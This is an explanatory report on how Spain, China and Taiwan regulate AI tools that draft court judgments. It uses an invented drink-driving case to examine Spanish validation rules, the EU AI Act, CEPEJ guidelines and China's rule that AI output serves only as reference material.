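# AI-Drafted Judgments and the Rule That the Judge Alone Decides in Spain, China and Taiwan

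## What judges decide and what drafting tools write

A judgment is the document in which a court announces its decision in a case and gives its reasons. Judges and their clerks used to write all of it. Courts in Spain, China and Taiwan now let judges use artificial intelligence (AI) drafting tools for some of the writing, or are testing such use. These tools produce all or part of the text of a judgment, which a judge may then use, change or discard. In all three places, the judge must still perform the core judicial tasks, which are weighing the evidence, finding the facts, interpreting and applying the law, and setting the sentence.

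The condition is hard to apply because most of what a judge decides is communicated in writing. A tool that writes "the court does not believe the defendant" has produced the words of a finding of fact. Whether a judge also made that finding depends on what the judge did before signing, which readers cannot tell from the text.

### The parts of a criminal judgment

Article 308 of Taiwan's Code of Criminal Procedure, reproduced on the Taiwanese legal reference site Legis-Pedia, requires a judgment to contain a main text and reasons, and for a guilty verdict also the facts of the crime. The main text gives the verdict and the sentence, while the reasons cover the assessment of the evidence, the legal reasoning and the explanation of the sentence. Spanish and mainland Chinese judgments contain much the same parts but put the ruling at the end.

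An invented case shows what goes into each part. At 22:10 a neighbour sees a car mount the kerb and stop outside a block of flats. The driver looks unsteady, and the neighbour calls the police. Officers reach the driver's flat at 22:50, and a breath test five minutes later gives a reading well above the criminal limit. The driver admits driving but says the drinking came afterwards, with two large brandies at the kitchen table to calm down after hitting the kerb. The officers photograph an open brandy bottle. They also find a restaurant bill printed at 21:40 for a meal for two and a bottle of wine. The friend who shared the meal says the driver drank only water.

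The offence consists in driving with too much alcohol in the body. The test shows the level at 22:55, and the driver stopped driving at 22:10. If the court believes the brandy story, or cannot rule it out, an ordinary drink-driving charge fails. A judgment that convicts might contain these sentences:

| Part | Sentence | Routine or decision |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural history | "The prosecutor filed the indictment on 3 March, and the court heard the case on 20 May." | Routine. A clerk can check it against the file. |
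| Facts found | "At 22:10 the defendant stopped the car outside the flats." | Routine here, because nobody disputes it. |
| Facts found | "The defendant drank the alcohol before driving." | Decision. Guilt depends on it. |
| Assessment of evidence | "The breath test at 22:55 gave a reading above the limit." | Routine, unless the defence attacks the device. |
| Assessment of evidence | "The court does not believe that the defendant drank only at home." | Decision. |
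| Legal reasoning | "Whoever drives with more than the permitted level of alcohol commits an offence." | Routine. It copies the statute. |
| Legal reasoning | "The reading at 22:55 is enough to prove the level at 22:10." | Decision. |
| Sentence | "The court has considered the defendant's schooling, work, family and conduct after the offence." | Routine in its wording. |
| Verdict and sentence | "The defendant is guilty. The court imposes three months' imprisonment." | Decision. |

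The two sentences under "facts found" have the same form, so grammar does not separate the two kinds. Taiwanese case law offers a rough test. In a ruling annotated by the legal scholar Su Kai-ping (蘇凱平), the court held that a statement in a judgment counts as a fact of the crime only if it covers an element of the offence, such as intent. The judge must give evidence and reasons for those facts, but not for mere narrative about what happened before or after. By that test, the mounted kerb is narrative, and "before driving" is an element.

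Taiwan's law also requires that second kind of sentence when it lets judges write less. In 2004 the legislature allowed a short form of judgment for minor convictions, including prison terms of less than six months. According to the law firm TIPLO (2004), the short form must still give the reasons for rejecting evidence in the defendant's favour. So even a short-form conviction in the invented case would have to explain why the judge rejected the brandy story and the friend's statement.

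Repetitive wording is a poor guide to which parts of a judgment a machine can safely write, most of all in sentencing. Taiwanese judgments commonly list the defendant's education, job, income and family in one long sentence and then state the penalty, without explaining which factors counted for or against the defendant, or by how much. This is about the most formulaic passage in the judgment, but the judge has wide discretion over the penalty. A tool could write the passage perfectly and the reader would still not know why the penalty was three months, just as the reader does not know when a judge writes it.

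Spain's constitution requires every judgment to state its grounds, and Taiwan's code treats a judgment with missing or contradictory reasons as unlawful in itself. A fluent draft can formally satisfy both rules before any judge has read it.

### How a drafting tool produces text

The simplest drafting tool is a template, a fixed text with gaps for the name, the date and the breath reading, which software fills from the court's records. A template cannot invent facts, but it also has no gap for unusual ones, such as brandy drunk at the kitchen table.

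Newer tools use a large language model, which is a statistical model trained on a vast collection of text. The tool gives the model some combination of the indictment, the case file and past judgments, along with an instruction to write a draft. An indictment is the prosecutor's account, so a draft that relies mainly on it starts from one side's version of events.

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From all the text so far it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole draft is the product of these steps:

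P(draft | input) = P(token 1 | input) × P(token 2 | input, token 1) × P(token 3 | input, tokens 1 and 2) × …

Because the pick is random, identical requests can produce different drafts. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) point this out in *JudgeGPT*, their comparison of AI in the courts of Brazil, China and the United States, and regard it as a particular problem for courts, which have to be consistent.

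Suppose the draft in the drink-driving case has reached the words "the defendant's account of drinking at home is". The next words could be "credible" or "not credible". If most of the judgments in the training data rejected such accounts, "not credible" starts out more likely. The case file can change those odds, since the bottle and the friend's statement are also part of the input, and a strong current model will produce a sensible-looking discussion of both. But unless its designers have built in a stop, the model will keep writing when the text moves from routine material to a decision.

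Developers add two things to make the output more like a judgment than a guess. The first is retrieval, in which a search program finds statutes and earlier judgments that seem relevant and the software pastes them into the model's input. Retrieval is a form of what Ferrari and colleagues call grounding, which ties the output to sources a reader can check. But the selection of cases can influence the draft, so if the search returns five convictions and no acquittals, the draft will probably read like another conviction. Ferrari and colleagues class the search for similar cases as a high-risk use when the rulings it finds serve as models for the new one, because it begins to approach the core of judging.

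The second addition is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a narrower set of texts. Peng and Lei (2025), in *A Keyword-Guided Training Approach to Large Language Models for Judicial Document Generation*, tried it on Taiwanese criminal judgments in injury cases. They collected 9,103 judgments, used a model to extract ten keywords from each, and kept the 7,607 records where the extraction worked. They then trained several small open models to write the first 500 or 1,000 words of a judgment from its keywords. For two of these models, they also trained a separate scoring model on pairs of texts, one by the court and one by a machine, with the court's text always labelled "better". They then trained the drafting model to raise its score, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting version.

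Peng and Lei scored the drafts with ROUGE, a family of measures from 0 to 1 of how much two texts overlap in wording. On the version that counts single words, the general-purpose model Llama 3 8B rose from 0.16 to 0.37 after fine-tuning. TAIDE-LX-7B, a model built for Taiwan, rose from 0.37 to 0.52 after both stages. The trained models wrote drafts structured like a judgment, with the facts and reasons in their proper places and the right people in the right roles.

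One of those drafts also included an eight-month prison sentence for the defendant. The text that Peng and Lei had supplied did not state the penalty and only referred the reader to the main text for it. The program was working normally. Judgments of this kind usually name a penalty, so one was a likely continuation. The overlap score did not help catch the error because, as Peng and Lei observe, a draft with the correct vocabulary can score well even if its legal outcome is wrong. The training target had the same gap, since it rewarded resemblance to what courts write without measuring whether the draft was right about the case.

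These models were small and far weaker than those available now, so the experiment gives no error rate for a tool that a court might buy today. The test was also easier than real drafting in one respect, because the keywords came from the finished judgment, which no real drafting tool has. But the error arose in a way that still applies to current tools: when the input lacks something that a judgment normally contains, the model is most likely to fill the gap with something plausible.

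Invented citations arise in the same way. A case reference has a fixed pattern of court, year and number, and a model can generate a string that fits the pattern whether or not the case exists. A judge can catch an invented citation by looking it up. Invented facts can be harder to spot. If the neighbour in the drink-driving case reported only that the driver looked unsteady, but a draft adds that the neighbour smelled alcohol, the judge will find the mistake only by going back to the statement.

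### Cloud services and on-premises systems

A language model needs powerful machines, and with a cloud service an outside provider runs them. The court's software sends text from the file to the provider's data centre, the model runs there, and the draft comes back. The court gets a strong model without buying hardware, but the driver's address, the breath test and the friend's statement leave its control. What happens to them next depends on the contract, the law that binds the provider, and the provider's security. The provider may also replace the model with a newer one, so the same file could yield a different draft in June than in May.

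An on-premises system runs on machines that the court controls, so case files do not go to an outside provider. The court needs hardware, technical staff and a model that it is free to install, usually one that the developer lets others download. This limits the choice of models, and the court may have to accept a weaker one. But the court decides when to change versions, and it can keep its own record of inputs and outputs.

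Where a drafting tool is hosted mostly determines who can see the case file. It has little effect on accuracy, because a tool running in the courthouse can produce an invented eight-month sentence as easily as one running in a data centre abroad.

### The rule that the judge decides

Only certain people and bodies have the power to judge, so even a flawless draft is not a judgment. Under Article 117 of Spain's constitution, independent judges who are subject only to the rule of law administer justice, and only the courts may exercise judicial power. Spain's *Organic Law on the Judiciary*, the statute that governs the court system, repeats this restriction. In Taiwan, Article 80 of the constitution requires judges to hold trials independently, in accordance with statute and free from any interference.

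Article 131 of the *Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (2018) also bars interference by administrative organs, social organisations and individuals, but it grants independence to "the people's courts" and does not mention the individual judge. Under Article 133, the courts answer to the people's congresses that created them.

A Spanish or Taiwanese judge who thinks that a drafting tool is influencing a decision too much can therefore invoke a constitutional guarantee addressed to judges. China's constitution has no equivalent guarantee for judges, so the rule that the judge decides has to come from elsewhere. For AI, it comes chiefly from the policy of the Supreme People's Court (SPC), the country's highest court. None of the three constitutions specifies when an AI draft amounts to interference.

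### Why courts want drafts

The most obvious reason is the number of cases. A judge in Taiwan's district courts closes between 56 and 80 cases a month, according to a 2019 figure that Peng and Lei cite. That is roughly three every working day, and judges have to hold hearings and read files as well as write judgments.

Many of these cases are also very alike. Ferrari and colleagues, one of whom is a federal judge in Brazil, describe judges writing nearly the same judgment again and again. They also cite an IBM figure that some AI systems cut processing time by more than half, which deserves some caution because IBM sells such systems. For China they give further motives: pressure to standardise a very large court system, the state's ambition to lead in AI, and a wish to extend the reach and legitimacy of the courts.

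Drink-driving cases show why drafting tools are attractive. The statute is the same each time, the main evidence is a number from a device, and a driver who confesses leaves little to argue about. Taiwanese law already lets judges borrow text in such cases. A court can convict without an ordinary trial when a confession or other evidence on file is sufficient. If it agrees with the prosecutor on the facts, the evidence and the applicable provisions, its judgment may simply refer to the prosecutor's document. Having a machine draft an uncontested conviction is a fairly small step further. The problem is that the case of the driver with the brandy bottle comes in with the same charge and the same kind of reading, and its draft will look much like the others.

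Spain gives an AI draft no legal effect until a judge has personally reviewed and validated it. In China, AI output serves only as reference material, and the judge remains responsible for the decision. Taiwan limits what the tool may do and runs it on the courts' own machines.

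## Spain's rule that a draft has no effect until the judge validates it

Spain regulates AI drafts through Royal Decree-law 6/2023 (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2023), a government decree with the force of a statute. Most of it deals with electronic case files, online notices and video hearings, but the three articles of chapter VII cover procedural steps and documents that software produces. The decree determines when a draft becomes a decision. In January 2026 the General Council of the Judiciary (CGPJ), which governs and disciplines Spanish judges, added an instruction on how judges may use AI, including what they must do with a draft before it becomes a decision.

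### Automated, proactive and assisted actions

Article 56 defines an automated action as a procedural step that a "suitably programmed" system takes with no human involvement in the individual case. The step may be a formality or a simple decision, but it cannot require legal interpretation. The article's non-exhaustive examples include numbering the pages of a file, issuing copies and declaring a judgment final. A proactive action is an automated action that the system starts by itself, using information from one file to send a notice or produce an effect elsewhere. In both cases the courts must be able to trace and justify what the software did, do the same thing without it, and reverse the result.

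In an assisted action (*actuación asistida*) under article 57, the system generates a full or partial draft of a complex document from data, possibly with algorithms. The draft may serve as the basis or support for a decision, but it becomes a decision only when the competent authority validates and signs the final text, which must also meet the ordinary requirements of procedural law. Depending on the document, that authority is a judge, a prosecutor or a *letrado*, the legally trained official who runs the court office.

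A draft that the judge doesn't validate has no effect, however long it sits in the system. A legislature could have chosen the opposite default, in which a draft takes effect unless the judge objects within a set number of days, but then a judge too busy to review the draft would decide the case by doing nothing.

The boundary between articles 56 and 57 also determines where courts may use a language model. In *Una cartografía de las actuaciones procesales automatizadas* (2026), Julià-Pijoan argues that article 56 leaves no room for AI. The decree uses the words "data" and "algorithms" for assisted actions but "suitably programmed" for automated ones, a phrase taken almost unchanged from a 2007 law on electronic public services. A system programmed in this sense follows rules that a person wrote in advance, such as "if X happens, do Y". Developers train a language model instead of writing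 such rules for it. Julià-Pijoan adds that article 56 requires courts to be able to trace and justify every automated action, which is difficult with a language model.

On this reading, a rule-based program may check whether a creditor has attached an invoice and then issue a demand for payment, while a language model may only propose text to a person. The wording of the two articles supports that, though some tasks that look like checking may also require interpretation. Julià-Pijoan treats the admission of a payment-order claim as mere verification, because the court only has to see that a documented debt exists and is due. But when the debtor is a consumer, a Spanish judge must also look for unfair terms in the contract, which requires legal judgment.

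### From request to signature

The Consejo General del Poder Judicial's *Instrucción 2/2026, sobre la utilización de sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) took effect on 30 January 2026, the day the gazette published it. Clause 7, on draft decisions, sets out article 57 as a sequence of steps.

Judges may use only AI systems provided by the CGPJ or by the administration responsible for justice in their area. According to *Innovación en Justicia* (2025), a slide deck from the Ministerio de la Presidencia, Justicia y Relaciones con las Cortes, twelve autonomous communities have their own powers over the administration of justice, and there are eight case-management systems across the country. The ministry is responsible for justice in the remaining territory. A judge in Barcelona and a judge in Murcia may therefore have quite different drafting tools, or one may have none.

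Both the decree and the instruction allow the system to generate a draft only when the judge asks for one, which rules out software that places a proposed judgment in every new file. This offers modest protection by letting the judge study the case without seeing a machine's answer to it.

The judge must be free to change any part of the draft, including the outcome. This requirement also applies to the software, so a tool that locked the verdict or limited the judge to a fixed list of outcomes would breach it. Neither the decree nor the instruction requires the judge to explain a departure from the draft.

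Before validating a draft, the judge must give it a "personal, complete and critical" review. This is the instruction's main addition to the statute, because Article 57 requires validation but does not mention review. A review is not personal if the judge leaves the checking to a clerk, and it is not critical if the judge only corrects the spelling. It is less clear what a "complete" review requires.

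Once the judge validates the text, it becomes a judgment like any other. The judge is fully and solely responsible for it, even if software wrote the first version, and so cannot answer a complaint about an invented fact by blaming the tool.

### Prohibited uses and outside tools

Clause 8 limits what judges may do even with an official tool. They may not delegate or automate the decision, the assessment of facts and evidence, or the interpretation and application of the law. They also may not copy AI text into a decision without the same personal, complete and critical validation. The clause also restricts processing specially protected personal data and, unless a law expressly allows it, profiling people. The data restriction could matter a good deal in criminal cases, where files often contain medical reports.

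Judges may not use AI results that "condition", directly or indirectly, their independence or freedom of judgment. Taken literally, this prohibition would forbid what clause 7 allows. Article 57 lets a draft serve as the basis of a decision, and it is hard to see how a draft could do that without influencing the decision at least indirectly. The prohibition makes more sense as a ban on pressure, such as a target for the share of drafts that judges accept.

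Clause 9 bars judges from using tools from outside the justice system, such as a commercial chatbot, in their judicial work. The one exception is for preparation and study, when a judge may have an outside tool summarise, translate or analyse material that comes exclusively from open sources. Open sources are those that anyone can lawfully consult without legal or technical restrictions. That seems to exclude a subscription database of legal commentary, since the public cannot read it freely.

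No exception applies to court data, which the instruction defines as any information in the proceedings that judges can access through their work. This category is much wider than personal data, so deleting the names from a witness statement does not make it lawful to paste the statement into a chatbot.

| Task | Official tool | Outside tool |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise a freely available article on alcohol in the blood | Allowed | Allowed |
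| Summarise a witness statement from the file | Allowed, as an aid to study | Forbidden, even without names |
| Draft a judgment | Allowed at the judge's request, with full review before validation | Forbidden |
| Decide whether a witness is truthful | Forbidden | Forbidden |

These rules depend on who supplies the tool and do not expressly specify where the servers must be located. An administration could buy a cloud service for its judges, as long as the service meets the instruction's data requirements. These include security against unauthorised access, traceable operations and a guarantee that nobody can reuse the data for another purpose.

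### Who checks the official tools

Judges cannot inspect a language model themselves, so a rule that confines them to official tools works only as well as the checks on those tools. For those checks, the instruction builds on a policy on AI in the justice system that the state technical committee on electronic judicial administration (CTEAJE) adopted on 21 June 2024. The committee brings together the CGPJ, the prosecution service, the justice ministry and the autonomous communities with powers over justice.

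According to the CGPJ's summary, the policy requires human review of all content that directly or indirectly affects people's rights, a check for bias, and prior authorisation of every application. It makes the CGPJ responsible for quality control and auditing of systems that affect judicial work. Auditors are to collect and analyse data on the algorithms' performance to find errors, bias and unwanted behaviour. The committee's members have also set up a register of AI projects and a protocol for launching new ones.

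Clause 5 of the instruction repeats the rule that tools supplied by the administrations "will be subject to" quality control and audit by the CGPJ, but it does not specify whether the audit must happen before judges start using a tool. Clause 9 bans tools that do not meet the conditions in clause 6.2, but clause 6.2 only confines AI to a supporting role. The reference seems to be a mistake for clause 5.2. If so, unaudited tools are forbidden, though a judge reading the published text could reasonably think otherwise.

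The audit clause also does not cover tools that the CGPJ itself supplies. The CGPJ is free to check its own products, but the instruction creates no outside auditor for them. The decree allows the CTEAJE to define the specifications of any automated, proactive or assisted system and to audit its source code. The CTEAJE does not have to use these powers, and it is unclear how they fit with the CGPJ's role.

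Article 58 of the decree also requires the "decision criteria" of all three types of system to be public and objective, with a record of the decisions taken. This requirement suits older software better than language models. An administration can publish the criterion used by a program that checks whether a claim is below a certain sum, but publishing a language model's billions of numerical parameters would not tell a defendant why the draft rejected a witness. It would be odd to exempt assisted systems on the ground that they make no decisions and so have no decision criteria, since the article covers assisted actions.

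### Working drafts and drafts of decisions

Clauses 6.3(c) and 7 of the instruction seem at first to contradict each other. Clause 6.3(c) lets judges use AI for outlines, summaries and internal working drafts, provided that these do not have the character of a decision or replace the judge's personal drafting of decisions. Clause 7 allows AI drafts of the decisions themselves. If a judge signs such a draft with small changes, it has plainly replaced some of the judge's personal drafting.

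Under clause 7.4, the AI draft is the text that becomes the judgment, since the clause refers to the judge modifying the draft before "its validation" as a decision. Clause 8 supports this reading, because it bans AI content in judgments only where proper validation is missing. A strict reader could instead try to reconcile the provisions by treating personal drafting as the general duty and the AI draft as something the judge consults when writing the judgment. Clause 7.1 gives this some support, since it describes drafts as instruments of assistance.

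The better reading is that clause 7 is a special rule for drafts of decisions, and clause 6.3(c) covers everything else. Clause 6.4 practically confirms this by referring drafts of decisions to clause 7. On this reading, an AI summary of the evidence is a working document as long as it stays among the judge's notes. If the judge pastes it into the judgment, it becomes AI content in a decision and needs full validation, but others may not notice that this has happened.

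A "complete" review must at least mean that the judge reads every sentence of the draft. But reading the draft alone will not expose invented facts or reveal an omitted witness. The instruction's preamble supports a more demanding standard, since the CGPJ wrote there that judges themselves must verify the facts and select, interpret and apply the law, using their own intellect and will. To do that, a judge has to know the file independently of the draft.

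The need for complete review limits how much time a tool can save. For a payment order with three documents, the review might take minutes. In a contested trial, the judge would still have to go through the evidence, and the tool would mainly save typing. Heavy caseloads put judges under considerable pressure to review less thoroughly. Perich Señé and Sánchez Pérez (2026), in *Inteligencia artificial, justicia y Estado de Derecho*, report that Spain has 11.8 judges per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with a European average of about 22, and had 4.18 million cases pending in 2024.

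Clause 7.3 provides that AI drafts are never "automated decisions". The CGPJ gave no reason for including this, but its obvious use within Spanish law is to keep drafts under article 57. If they counted as automated actions, article 56 would forbid any draft that interprets the law, which nearly every draft judgment does.

Data protection law is probably another reason for the rule. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A separate directive contains a comparable rule for criminal matters. If a judge truly reviews the draft, the decision is not based solely on automated processing.

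But a label in a CGPJ instruction cannot settle a question of EU law. In SCHUFA (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company's automated credit score was itself an automated decision where lenders drew strongly on it in deciding whether to sign a contract. A defendant could try the same argument against a court whose judges signed nearly every draft unchanged. Credit scoring is different from judging and the argument might fail, but its strength would depend on how the judges used the drafts, and clause 7.3 does not affect that.

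### The drafting projects

According to the instruction's preamble, several administrations are developing AI to draft judgments, some of them with help from CENDOJ, the CGPJ's documentation centre. The CGPJ singles out a project for the commercial courts, for which it had already set requirements. Its data protection directorate, which supervises how courts process personal data, set those on data protection, and its Permanent Commission set those on AI.

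The preamble does not list the requirements, so readers of the published instruction cannot tell whether this project must meet stricter conditions than clause 7 imposes on everyone. This is a weakness in a system that relies on the CGPJ's approval, because a lawyer in a commercial court who wants to know what the tool may do with a client's file can consult only the general rules.

Spanish commercial courts hear passengers' claims against airlines, so the project may be connected with an assistant that the ministry announced for those claims in May 2025. The ministry planned a second assistant for payment orders, a quick procedure for collecting documented debts that accounts for up to 60% of incoming civil cases. CENDOJ is a partner in both.

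The ministry said the software assistant would analyse the documents in a case, identify the main points, compare them with similar cases and propose alternatives. The judge would then confirm each point as relevant or discard it. The assistant would write a draft only after that, and the judge would review and edit it.

This order has an advantage over a tool that produces a finished judgment at once, because the judge makes some choices before seeing a full text. The software still selects the points, though, and a judge can more easily discard a point on the screen than notice a missing one. Even air claims contain real disputes. EU law sets fixed sums for long delays, but an airline does not have to pay if extraordinary circumstances caused the delay, and a court has to decide whether a particular storm qualifies.

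Catalonia is testing its own tool, AI4Justice, which the company Connecthink Innovation developed with the Catalan government, according to Perich Señé and Sánchez Pérez. It covers work from the first handling of documents to the draft decision and is meant for repetitive disputes over mortgage interest floors, revolving credit cards and flights. Judges of the Barcelona provincial court have tried using it to draft appeal decisions. Perich Señé and Sánchez Pérez say both AI4Justice and the ministry's assistants are still in development.

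Other tools do not draft decisions. The CGPJ's KENDOJ suite compares judgments, writes summaries and answers questions about long case files. On 1 October 2026 the justice ministry announced a tool for the Supreme Court. The ministry says it identifies and organises the key information in appeals so that judges and their legal staff can concentrate on the legal analysis (Ministerio de la Presidencia, Justicia y Relaciones con las Cortes, *El Ministerio crea una herramienta de IA para el Supremo*, 2026). The legal teams of the court's Civil Chamber received it (LegalToday, *El Ministerio crea una herramienta de IA para el Supremo*, 2026). As described, the tool falls under clause 6, which allows AI for analysing and classifying documents.

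The instruction's rules address judges, which leaves open a question about their legal teams. If a staff member uses an AI summary to prepare a proposal, the judge who adopts it may not know that it contains AI output. The principle of exclusive responsibility still applies, but the judge can hardly review that content critically as AI output without knowing it is there.

### How the EU AI Act classifies the tools

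The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Point 8(a) of Annex III lists among these the systems intended for use by a judicial authority, or on its behalf, to help research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. A tool that reads a file and proposes a reasoned judgment closely fits that description.

Under Article 6(3) of the Act, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The system must also meet one of several conditions, such as performing a narrow procedural task, improving the result of work that a person has already completed, or performing a preparatory task for an assessment. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

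A supplier would have a weak argument that every Spanish drafting tool is merely preparatory because the draft has no legal effect before validation. Annex III covers systems that assist a court, so a tool cannot be exempt just because it only assists. Influence on the outcome also matters under the Act, and a draft with no legal force can still influence the outcome strongly. A tool that polishes the style of a judgment the judge has already written has a much better claim to exemption, and so, probably, does one that sorts appeals by subject.

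High-risk status brings duties on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. These duties do not yet apply to Annex III systems, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, Spain relies mainly on the decree and the instruction.

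On Julià-Pijoan's reading of the decree, Spain's automated actions fall outside the Act, which does not cover software that only executes rules written by people. This is odd, because drafts that a judge must approve are probably high-risk under the Act, while no person takes part in an individual automated action. The difference is defensible, since fixed rules are predictable and the decree confines them to simple matters. But Julià-Pijoan points out that it leaves automated actions without specific regulation, and calls for stronger safeguards in how administrations design and run them.

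In October 2024 the CGPJ also asked to become the market surveillance authority for AI that affects the justice system, which would let it enforce the Act in the courts. The government's draft bill of March 2025 would give that role to the CGPJ's data protection directorate. The aim is to keep the executive from supervising judges' tools. The CGPJ would then supply some tools, audit others and enforce the Act, which makes it more important to ask who would check the tools it supplies.

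### The Council of Europe's guidelines

The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ) is a body of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU. CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the use of generative artificial intelligence for courts*, adopted in December 2025, do not bind Spain, although the CGPJ cites them in its preamble. They credit a Spanish judge, Javier Ercilla García, as the expert. The justice ministry later invited CEPEJ to present them to the Spanish judiciary in Madrid, according to the Council of Europe's *High-level discussion of the CEPEJ Guidelines*.

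The CEPEJ guidelines and Spanish law share the main principle that AI output never binds a judge, who must review it thoroughly and remains exclusively responsible. They differ on which cases are suitable. CEPEJ recommends introducing generative AI in phases, starting with administrative work. Drafts that incorporate case law come only in the last part of the last phase, and only in highly standardised procedures with settled precedents. Each step in that phase needs specific approval and a plan for reversing it.

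The recommended pilots are payment orders, small claims, standard administrative fines and similar matters with only documentary evidence. The ministry's plan for payment orders is consistent with this recommendation. CEPEJ would restrict generative AI to technical support in cases that may lead to loss of liberty or that involve minors or fundamental rights. The Spanish decree and instruction do not exclude any type of case from AI drafting.

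The guidelines and the decree also differ over who activates the tool. Under the Spanish decree, the judge has to request each draft. According to paragraph 43 of the guidelines, judges should not need to take any specific step to activate the system, and procedural law should determine in advance when the courts use it. This is meant to ensure consistency, so that two passengers from the same delayed flight are not treated differently because only one of their judges likes the software.

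CEPEJ tempers this elsewhere by saying that judges should keep the right to opt out of AI suggestions and should not have to justify departing from them. The remaining difference is over the default. Spain's choice gives up some consistency but lets a judge form a view of the case before a draft appears. That seems a good tradeoff in contested cases, where a first impression matters most, but less obviously so for large numbers of identical air claims.

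Two further recommendations go beyond the Spanish texts: parties should have a right to know which parts of a decision AI helped produce, and the state should be liable for harm its systems cause in the courts. The instruction assigns responsibility to the judge and leaves the state's liability to the general law.

### Objections to the Spanish rule

Spanish scholars complain that the statute lacks detail. Julià-Pijoan finds the rules on automated actions vague about their scope, the permitted technology, the safeguards, and whether the state or the autonomous communities should design the tools. *Uso indebido de la IA en resoluciones judiciales y actos procesales*, a forum of jurists in El Derecho, discusses the lack of a clear procedural framework for AI more generally.

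The instruction partly addresses this by giving judges a fairly detailed list of permitted and forbidden uses. But because it is only an instruction to judges, it cannot create a right of appeal for a defendant or amend the codes of procedure, and it does not apply to prosecutors or *letrados*, who may also validate drafts under article 57.

Another objection concerns authorship. Andrés Montalbán Losada, an administrative judge in Murcia, argues in the *Boletín Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), written with Piñeiro Vilas and Serrano, that the serious danger is a quiet, gradual loss of the judge's intellectual authorship. The judge would still sign the decision, and it would remain judicial in form, but the software would have selected the sources, ranked the arguments and made the answers uniform. In the same bulletin, Sandra María Piñeiro Vilas proposes adding "cognitive independence" to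 the traditional idea of judicial independence, meaning a judge's real ability to form a view, understand the reasons for a machine's recommendation and depart from it.

Montalbán Losada, who uses AI tools daily and does not want to ban them, argues that clear limits and a careful working method let a judge benefit from assistance without giving up the decision. That is plausible for a judge who has thought and written about the problem, but the rule also has to work for judges who have not. The instruction contains no procedure for noticing when a colleague has begun to approve drafts out of habit.

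Perich Señé and Sánchez Pérez raise a related worry about diluted responsibility, in which people shift moral responsibility for a decision onto a system. Spanish law addresses this directly by making the judge solely responsible. They also warn of doctrinal fossilisation, which sole responsibility does much less to prevent. If tools build drafts from earlier rulings and judges mostly accept them, the new rulings will resemble the old ones and may later serve as models themselves. The law might then stop developing even if every judge reviewed every draft conscientiously. Higher courts can break the pattern, but only if someone appeals.

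Training is a more practical concern. Galindo (2025), in *Alfabetización, justicia judicial e inteligencia artificial*, argues that legislation such as the 2023 decree is not enough for judges and lawyers to use AI effectively. The CGPJ promises courses, but the instruction provides only that judges "may" receive training. A judge can lawfully request a draft without having learned how language models produce false citations. CEPEJ, by contrast, recommends specialised training for judges who work directly with these systems.

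### The drink-driving case under Spanish law

The Spanish projects described above concern civil claims, so a judge who tries the driver with the brandy bottle would probably have no official tool for drafting the judgment. If the responsible administration supplied one, CEPEJ would advise against using it because the driver could go to prison. Spanish law would still allow the judge to use it, subject to the restrictions on sensitive data.

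Neither the decree nor the instruction regulates when the judge requests the draft, but the timing matters. If the judge requests it on the evening before the trial, the draft will be based on the indictment and the police file. A draft conviction will then already be in the system when the judge hears the friend testify that the driver drank only water. A judge who waits until after the hearing avoids this and can give the tool a fuller record.

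The draft includes the sentence "The restaurant bill shows that the defendant drank wine before driving." This sentence has no legal effect until the judge validates the draft. A personal, complete and critical review should catch the mistake in it, since the bill shows that the table ordered a bottle of wine but not who drank it. The judge should also check that the draft deals with the friend's statement, whether the times match the police report, and whether any evidence supports inferring the alcohol level at 22:10 from the reading at 22:55.

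On that last point, the judge may want to know how fast the body absorbs brandy. Clause 9 allows an outside chatbot to summarise freely available research. The judge may not type in the driver's reading and the times, even without a name, because they are court data. If the research proves decisive, it needs to enter the trial as evidence that both sides can contest.

Suppose the judge decides to acquit because the brandy story might be true. The judge may change anything in the draft, but changing "guilty" to "not guilty" is not enough, because the facts, the assessment of the evidence and the legal reasoning all lead to a conviction. The judge has to rewrite most of the text, whereas convicting would have taken only a signature. Legally, the judge is equally free to convict or acquit, but the draft makes acquitting much more work.

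If the judge convicts instead, the signature doesn't show whether the judge spent an hour with the file or two minutes. Either way, the judgment has the outward validation that article 57 requires, although only the longer reading is likely to satisfy clause 7. The instruction requires AI systems to keep their operations traceable, so a log might show when the judge opened the draft and how much of it changed. But that requirement is in the clause on data protection, and the court has no obligation to keep the original draft with the signed judgment.

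## China's rule that AI output is only reference material

In China, a judge may consult anything an AI system produces but may never let it replace the judge's own decision. The Supreme People's Court (SPC) set out this auxiliary principle in *关于规范和加强人工智能司法应用的意见* (2022), a set of policy opinions on the use of AI in the courts. China has no equivalent of Spanish validation. The SPC issued the Opinions as Fa Fa [2022] No. 33 on 8 December 2022, eight days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

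### The auxiliary principle word by word

Article 5 gives AI an auxiliary role in trial work and leaves its users free to make their own decisions. It prohibits AI from replacing the judge in deciding a case, "no matter what level technology reaches". The rule would therefore apply even to a program that found facts more reliably than any judge, so machine error cannot be the whole reason for it.

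The Opinions allow AI results to serve only as "reference" (参考) for trial work or for its supervision and management. They do not define the word, which in ordinary Chinese means something one may consult or ignore, and they do not specify how a judge should handle the output. One judge might compare every sentence of a draft with the file, while another signs the same draft after a glance, and both could claim to have used it for reference. Spain's instruction at least requires a personal, complete and critical review.

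The words "supervision and management" allow court leaders, as well as the judge on the case, to consult AI output when they check how a case is going.

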